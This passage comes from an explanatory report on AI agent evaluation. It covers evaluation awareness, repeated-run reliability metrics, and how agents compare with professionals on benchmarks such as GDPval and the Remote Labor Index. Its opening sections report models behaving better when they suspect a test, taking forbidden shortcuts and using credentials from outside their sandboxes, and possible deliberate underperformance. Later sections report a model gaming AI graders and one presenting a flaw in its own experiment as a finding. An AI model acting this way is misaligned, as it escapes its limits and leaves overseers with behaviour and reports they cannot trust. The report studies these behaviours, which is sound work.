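Opus 4.6 used its discovery to get answers, but the more common worry is that a model behaves better when it notices a test. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's tests of its conduct and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation", according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. By June 2026 Anthropic described this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized",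 so reading the model's written reasoning will not catch all of it.

Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looks for unspoken suspicion. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

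That article criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The company's other results give a partial answer. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Noticing the test might explain some of the improvement, but Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2, at 3.3%, with an awareness figure only one point above that of Mythos 5.1, so better training is probably the larger cause.

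*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that tested the effect directly. Peralice added one line to the start of the prompt for a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%, a difference that could easily be chance.

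The author calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author tried only the prompt change that had been most revealing in an earlier study. Other observations are consistent with it, however. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the author's whole set of traps, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, but it exploited real loopholes in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A model that avoids obvious traps but uses accidental loopholes will look more honest in tests than it is in real work.

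Awareness of being tested could also lower scores. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers whether a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or to improve its chances of release, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure to make the tests harder to recognize. It admits that its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect, and it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of how its own staff use the models, and outside testers.

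## Repeated runs of the same task

Most benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it completes. That share doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task again. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, solved 85.2% of MacAgentBench's tasks in at least one of their four versions but only 58.6% in all four. To measure this inconsistency, researchers restore the computer to its starting state and repeat the task, usually three to ten times.

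### Two ways to count success

pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Researchers average both over all the tasks in a test. pass@k comes from programming, where automatic tests can often pick out the one program that works. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer service agents.

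If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 40%, because four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes.

Two agents can both average a 60% success rate even if one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task.

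| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

A user can learn which jobs to give the consistent agent. The erratic agent can do almost any job within three tries, but the user has to check everything it produces, so it is the better choice only when checking takes little effort.

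Real agents fall between these extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit, found that Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs. Their pass^3 scores were 50.7% and 42.5%. If each model had a 59% chance of success on every task, both would have scored about 20%.

Many individual results can also change between runs while the average stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on both of two runs through 278 computer-use tasks, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. About 24 went from pass to fail, and as many went from fail to pass.

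### Do small errors add up?

People often argue that long tasks must be unreliable because small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes a 30-step task, about the length of a typical OSWorld task, 74% of the time (0.99<sup>30</sup>). At 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0, the same agent would succeed 4% of the time. To succeed half the time at that length, it could make only about one error in every 460 steps.

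*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this idea to METR's time horizons. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so the model doesn't quite fit.

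One of its assumptions is that errors are permanent. If the agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 73%. How much this matters depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed more than 10,000 attempts at tasks of varying length. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit near the start spoils everything after it, and more slowly on the other two kinds of step-by-step task.

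Mistakes matter less when an agent is breaking into a computer network, since a failed attempt often only wastes time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, and a median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A run that long almost certainly involves far more than 318 actions, so an agent that couldn't recover from errors would need to be nearly perfect at every step. If the model's true success rate on this task were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

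The argument also assumes that errors occur at random, but in practice they cluster by task. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran GPT and Claude agents three times on the same problems. Later runs succeeded 85% of the time (34 of 40) when the first run had succeeded, but only 30% of the time (12 of 40) when it had failed. METR's data show the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been.

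Clustering makes it hard to tell how errors arise within a task. Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Several researchers, including Ord in later work, have inferred that they do, because success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk predicts. But the average curve would flatten in the same way if every task had a constant risk and some tasks were riskier than others, because the long tasks that agents completed would mostly be low-risk ones.

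Repeated runs are a better test of whether the risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, doing a one-hour job correctly four times is as hard as doing a four-hour job once. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four successes in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which that length is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Repeated runs of a task therefore have the same outcome more often than a constant risk predicts, even after allowing for some tasks being riskier than others.

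Zhao suggests that the risk may rise as a task goes on, or that human working time may be a loose measure of a task's difficulty for an AI system. Only experiments that vary the length of the same task could distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, multiplying a per-step success rate by itself is a poor way to predict how an agent will do on a particular task. If the agent has already done the task correctly several times, the prediction will usually be too low.

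### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld. Over ten runs per task, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness succeeded every time on about 36% of tasks, only sometimes on about 42%, and never on about 22%. Its average success rate was 57.6%. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded ten times in a row, so its failures were also heavily concentrated on particular tasks.

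The researchers then changed one thing at a time to find out what made the results vary, and ran each task three times in each condition.

**Randomness.** A language model normally picks each token partly at random. The researchers turned off this randomness for three smaller open models, so that the same input would always produce the same output. In another condition, the model also wrote a plan in advance and followed it on every run.

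| pass^3 | Normal | No random choice of tokens | Also following a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Two models became more reliable and Qwen became less so. None became fully consistent, presumably because the desktop still varied, for instance in how quickly a program loaded. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to such changes, since an agent that always makes the same choice will repeat its mistakes.

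**Cosmetic changes.** In the next experiment, two of the three runs used a desktop with a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, and one of those two also had a different wallpaper. pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, though GPT-5's drop was small enough to be chance. Kimi K2.5's score hardly changed. The researchers consider all these changes cosmetic, but the time zone could affect tasks that involve dates.

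Many OSWorld instructions leave out something that the checker requires. GPT-5 rewrote them using the checker's code to add only the missing details, and people corrected 25 of the 361 results. In one faulty rewrite, a request to brighten a picture became a request to darken it because the checker's function had a misleading name. In another task, agents had to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using Google Scholar. The new wording named the file, the profile page and the six columns in order, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

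**Feedback.** In the last of these experiments, agents could retry a failed task up to five times. In one version, the harness reported only that the attempt had failed. In the other, a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. For example, when asked for "a note" on a slide, Kimi added a comment, and the simulated user replied that the text belonged in the speaker notes.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
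|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original, with retries after "that failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, with retries after an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Explanations had the largest effect on all three models, and nearly doubled Kimi's pass^3. Part of this gain came from a higher average success rate, but the agents also became more consistent. With the original instructions, Kimi's pass^3 was 70% of its average success rate, and with explanations it was 87%.

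The experiment overstates how much a real user could help, because the simulated user knew what the checker required and sometimes supplied the exact name of a hidden setting. A real user might not notice the mistake and wouldn't always know how to describe it.

The results also suggest that some of the measured unreliability comes from ambiguous instructions in the test. In the slide example, Kimi's reading of the request was reasonable. An agent that adds a comment on one run and speaker notes on the next looks inconsistent, but a person given the same instruction might do the same. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because even with clear instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one run in three on about a third of the tasks.

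Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers also gave agents a plan based on their earlier successes and failures at the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers think Claude did worse because it tends to write code, and the system that reviewed its earlier attempts often couldn't see what the code had changed. This method needs several practice runs and a reliable record of which ones succeeded, so it suits jobs that recur often.

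### Five attempts at an analyst's question

Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 as the main score for AA-AnalystAgent, a test it launched in August 2026. The test has 80 private questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Each model works in the same harness, where it can run code and fetch web pages, and attempts every question five times. The company justifies pass^5 by arguing that someone still has to check the answers of an agent that is right only some of the time, and that this checking is the work the agent was supposed to remove.

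Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^5 score at launch, solving 54% of the questions in all five runs. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 66%, but a pass^5 of only 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched Opus 5's average of 64% and solved 81% of the questions at least once, but it solved only 41% all five times and came ninth.

By early December, the top score for answering questions correctly in all five runs was 62.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved it at both "xhigh" and maximum effort, and OpenAI cited the figure when it launched the model. Other models have higher averages, including Inkling 2 Small, which leads with 71.3%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is third with 70.5%, so Astra's average can't be above 70.5%. If Astra had the same chance on every question, it would need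 an average of about 91% to get 62.5% right in all five runs. Its results must therefore be quite consistent, with most questions either right every time or wrong nearly every time.

Astra got five correct answers on 50 of the 80 questions. A difference of a few questions between models could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis chose questions that require judgment about sources and exceptions, so the result doesn't mean Astra would reliably answer 62.5% of a real analyst's questions.

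The company classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten models. In 57%, the model committed early to a wrong source or interpretation and defended it for the rest of the attempt. This would explain some of the inconsistency, because a model that starts each run with a different interpretation will reach a different answer. Skipped checks were also common, appearing in 39% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's failures.

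### Has reliability kept up with average success?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that it hadn't. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 tasks in the GAIA benchmark, which involve web research and files, and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They combined the results into one reliability score covering consistency, robustness and predictability.

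Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone rephrased the request.

The way the researchers measured consistency affects this conclusion. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The researchers chose this formula to separate consistency from ability, but a model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times out of five drops from 1 to 0.04. This may be one reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, though the researchers suggest instead that larger models know more ways to approach a task.

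pass^k rewards only repeated success, and on this measure several newer models have improved a great deal. *CUA-SWE* (2026) had agents build software and gave them three attempts at each task. On the game-making tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 62.1% at least once, twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 34.5% all three times, compared with 3.4% for Sol. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested how well agents trace the causes of software failures, OpenAI's Sol solved only 2 to 7 points more cases at least once than its smaller Luna model. But Luna gave mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, and Sol on just 7% to 8%.

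There is less evidence for computer use. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low effort on their 50 OSWorld tasks, and its average score, which includes partial credit, stayed within a few points from run to run. A steady average doesn't mean the agent succeeded on the same tasks each time, as GPT-5 mini's results on *ComponentBench* show.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and other companies' models don't always follow the same pattern. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on slightly more runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%). In five runs, Opus solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine every time, while Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most from run to run, even though its overall score hardly changed.

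The answer therefore depends on which models are tested and how reliability is measured. Up to mid-2026, reliability in the broad sense used by Rabanser and colleagues lagged well behind accuracy. Since then, OpenAI's strongest models have made large gains in repeated success on some tests, but succeeding many times in a row remains difficult. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 (March 2026) 20 times on each of a set of business workflows. The model solved 91% of them at least once and 31% all 20 times.

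Measures of consistency are themselves noisy. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent's results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one series of runs. When the researchers repeated 50 of those tasks under the same configuration, results varied on 46.0% of them.

### Remedies with measured effects

Asking the user has the best evidence of any remedy so far, given the large effect of explanations in the April study. However, the simulated user stepped in only after a failure, whereas a real agent would have to recognise that a request is unclear before it could ask. Clearer written instructions don't require the agent to do this, and they raised pass^3 by 12 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi.

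The retries after a bare "that failed" raised pass^3 by 10 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and 14 for Kimi, which shows how much a perfect check of the final result can help. An agent that checks its own work would probably gain less, because it may compare the result with the same misreading that caused the error. Checks for missing steps look more promising. For ten of the 12 models in *AeroCopilotBench*, more than half of the required steps left out in one run were performed in another run of the same task. The models could often do the steps they missed, and a checklist can catch that kind of mistake.

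Another remedy is to make several attempts and select one, though its value depends on how the selection works. For the erratic agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, accepting the majority answer raises the success rate only to 64.8% with three attempts and 68.3% with five. Selecting with a program that can recognise a correct answer raises it to the full pass@3 of 93.6%. On a task where the agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts lowers the rate to 35.2%. Multiple attempts therefore suit programming, where tests can identify a correct answer. Neither method changes the consistent agent's success rate.

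Voting works better on small steps than on whole tasks, as Meyerson and colleagues found with the Tower of Hanoi. The steps in office work are rarely as uniform as the moves in that puzzle.

Repeated runs also cost money, and some attempts have effects that nobody can undo. If an agent pays a supplier in each of three runs, choosing the best run afterwards does not reverse the other two payments. For such tasks, the agent would have to make its attempts as drafts or on a copy of the system, and carry out only the chosen one.

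## Agents' work judged against that of professionals

In December 2025 GPT-5.2 matched or beat experienced professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of office assignments. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, the same model produced work that a client would have accepted on only 2.5% of projects. Both tests compare the AI's results with those of professionals on work that people do for a living. The scores differ so much partly because the freelance projects are harder for AI and partly because the graders answer different questions.

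GDPval's graders compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and judge either that one is better or that they are equally good. The standard is therefore whatever the professional produced. If a brief has 20 requirements, and the professional met 17 and the AI 18, the AI may well win, although a client who insisted on all 20 would reject both. Other tests count a piece of work as a success only if it meets all or nearly all of the brief. Unless professionals take such a test too, a low score can mean either that the AI does worse than they would or that few people could meet the standard.

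### Blind comparisons with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) was designed to cover the occupations that contribute most to the US economy, and includes 44 from nine large sectors. According to OpenAI, an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its component tasks involved no physical work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

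Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the test came out in September 2025. Graders rated its work better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* described it as about as good as a human at government work. Three months later, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI that scores 50% is slightly worse than the professional. If the two were equally good and graders called a tie one time in ten, the AI would win 45% of comparisons and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. GPT-5.2 was well above 55%, but graders still preferred the professional's version in nearly three comparisons out of ten.

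Presentation may account for some of these wins. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files make up more than 80% of GDPval's deliverables. Opus 4.1 did well on these but lagged far behind people on plain text, where layout could not help. Clients also care about layout, so counting it is not a flaw in itself, but a grader comparing two financial workbooks may notice tidier formatting more easily than a wrong figure.

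GDPval also leaves out part of a professional's job, because each task comes with a written brief and the model delivers its work without discussing it with the client. Scores rose when Patwardhan and colleagues gave models more context, more reasoning effort and a better harness, but an employee often has to find the context without help.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. These figures show steady progress between models a few months apart, but not how any of the models compares with a professional, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

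### Real freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They collected 550 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). They left out work that requires physical labour, conversation with the client or a long wait to see whether it succeeded. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200; the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

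Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but reviewers would agree most of the time by chance because almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

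| System | Results from | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. Scale Labs says it scores systems on 230 private projects, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

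Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the first agents' failed projects, including drawings that looked like a child's, and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Some files were corrupt or empty. In some architectural projects the design of a house changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

Better models explain only part of the rise since then, because the first and last rows of the table also differ in the agents' setup. In 2025 each agent could spend at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much richer setup for the mid-2026 results. Agents worked for up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project,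 or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, so the model clearly mattered too.

If every project had used its whole budget, each accepted project would have cost $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. The agents' actual costs were lower, because the organisers set the caps high enough that most projects finished below them. But these estimates leave out the time someone must spend checking every deliverable to find the acceptable ones.

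The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons like METR's, but gave up because models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took freelancers longer, and some were slightly more likely to. Current models finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but fail at short jobs such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. METR's method works because a task's length is a fair guide to its difficulty within software work, but length is a poor guide across work as varied as ring design and animation.

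### When an AI does the grading

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace them with a model. The Center for AI Safety tested this by building an AI judge that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its combined pass rate for four earlier models matched the reviewers' rate, about 3%, and then tried the judge on two newer models.

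| Model | Reviewers' pass rate | AI judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but rated the new ones two to three times as capable as they were. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which an architect would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture, and AI judges are often no better at operating 3D software than the agents they grade.

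Cheaper versions of GDPval also use AI judges. OpenAI's automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA v2, a separate test from OpenAI's GDPval v2. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a rotating panel of three frontier models replaced the single judge used in the first version. The result is an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rather than a share of tasks. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5.

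AI judges may favour some models more than others. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, based partly on users' reactions. If it is right, tests with AI judges will rank Astra higher than human clients would.

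### Meeting every requirement

Agents' Last Exam avoids much of this problem by using tasks whose outcomes can be verified. More than 250 industry experts helped build it, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). It has over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields chosen from the US government's classification of occupations. Agents work through long professional workflows in real software. In June 2026, the systems tested fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

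On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 58 of 122 tasks in full (47.5%) and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 53 of 113 (46.9%). The leaderboard left out Fable's nine fallback tasks. With those included, Fable's pass rate would have been between 43.4% if it had failed them all and 50.8% if it had passed them all. Passing five would have tied it with Astra, so it is unclear from these pass rates which model is better.

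OpenAI instead advertised the partial score, on which Astra leads by 5.5 points. This much larger gap suggests that Astra got further on the tasks it did not finish, although the difference in task lists affects this measure as well. OpenAI also estimated that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable, and less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz calls the comparison with Fable the most extreme of OpenAI's launch charts, since Fable ran at its maximum effort. In most of the other charts, too, the two companies' best scores are similar and OpenAI's models reach any given score at a far lower price. OpenAI chose which charts to show, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a price gap this large.

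*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a stricter test of routine business work. Its makers work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and based the tasks on workflows from its platform. A task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging program at once. An agent might have to read a customer's request, check a policy document to see who can approve it, correct the customer's record and notify the right colleague. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading.

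The agent does this work without a screen, by searching for the commands that each application accepts from other programs and then sending them. Version 1.0.6 has 600 public tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, according to *AssetForge* (2026), which describes a way of generating practice tasks for such agents. An agent can respond at most 50 times per task. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places, and gives no credit for a workflow that is nearly right.

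In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%. In September Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4% in OpenAI's launch table. By November Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The rise is very fast for a test with no partial credit. But a business that gave these workflows to the best agent would still find nearly half of them wrong or unfinished, and an incorrect customer record can be harder to notice than a missing one. The 600 public tasks could have ended up in models' training data, though *AssetForge* found no overlap between them and its own training material.

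Results in finance depend heavily on the pass mark. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, with 76.67% accuracy. Each test cost $15.93 and took about half an hour. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test for tax work, an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% on a detailed marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best pass rate at 10.8%, compared with 9.6% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The test's 50 assignments cover matters such as partnerships, estates and international tax, with about 36 files each, and agents have to find issues that the client may have overlooked.

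An agent that scored 77% on every tax assignment would pass none of them under the 95% threshold, so the two results are more compatible than they look. That threshold is reasonable for a tax return, where one missed issue can cost the client money. But it makes the score hard to compare with a person's, since accountants' colleagues normally review their work before it goes out.

Two other tests look at spreadsheet work in more depth. *MBABench* (2026) covers finance tasks from start to finish, and *MBABench-2.0* (2026) extends this to qualities of a spreadsheet that are harder to verify. For example, a formula can give the right total today but the wrong one for next year's figures if someone typed a number into it instead of linking it to a cell. OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the second version.

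The leading company also changes with the profession. Claude models take the top three places on the tax test, but OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable 5.2 on a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, at about a sixth of the cost. Any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the legal test's main measure.

### Choosing the next experiment

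Most of these tests measure how well an agent carries out a job that somebody else has defined. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure research taste, the ability to decide which experiment is worth running. It gave AI systems and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for everyone. This separates judgment from coding speed, which would otherwise give AI systems a large advantage.

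Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had worked in directly related research at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review before attempting a problem. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same limits on time and computing power as the AI, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

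Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts did. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best models of that month were probably a quarter to a third as efficient as the experts.

The comparison is demanding because it uses the best attempt on each problem, but only about three experts tried each one, so the best attempt doesn't show what the best researchers in the field could do. Researchers also normally work on a question for months and can now use AI. The result fits only partly with METR's finding that models struggle to design useful new tests of AI systems. Efficiency can be calculated only for problems with a measurable outcome, like those in TasteVal, whereas METR's staff had to judge whether a design was worth pursuing at all. Models may be much better at searching for a good result than at deciding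 which results would matter.

### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI gave models the jobs its own staff do and marked the results as it would an employee's. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

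A person who submitted work at the 65% level would have to revise it. Some of the failures were more serious than a missing detail. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the output limit set too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models, which would have misled anyone who read only the report. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it crammed so much into a chart that its point was lost. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

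Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The removal is evidence of progress, but the average score understates progress because Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation with its own habits and style, so another employer might get a different result. However, its staff have an advantage over most graders because they know what the work is for and would have to use it.

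## Use in real workplaces: trials and company records

An agent that can't do Epoch AI's jobs alone may still help the people who do them. That depends on how much time they spend instructing it and checking its work, which benchmarks leave out. Suppose a report takes an analyst two hours. With an agent, the analyst spends 20 minutes writing instructions, 10 minutes waiting and 30 minutes checking the draft. If the draft is usable, the analyst has saved an hour. If it isn't, and the analyst starts again by hand, the job takes three hours. The agent saves time on average only if more than half of its drafts are usable. If checking took 10 minutes instead of 30, more than a third would be enough.

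A randomised trial counts all of this time. Researchers randomly assign the tool to some people or tasks, then compare how long the work takes or how much people finish. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading, because early users may be more skilled than their colleagues or have jobs that suit the tool better.

### Early trials in software and office work

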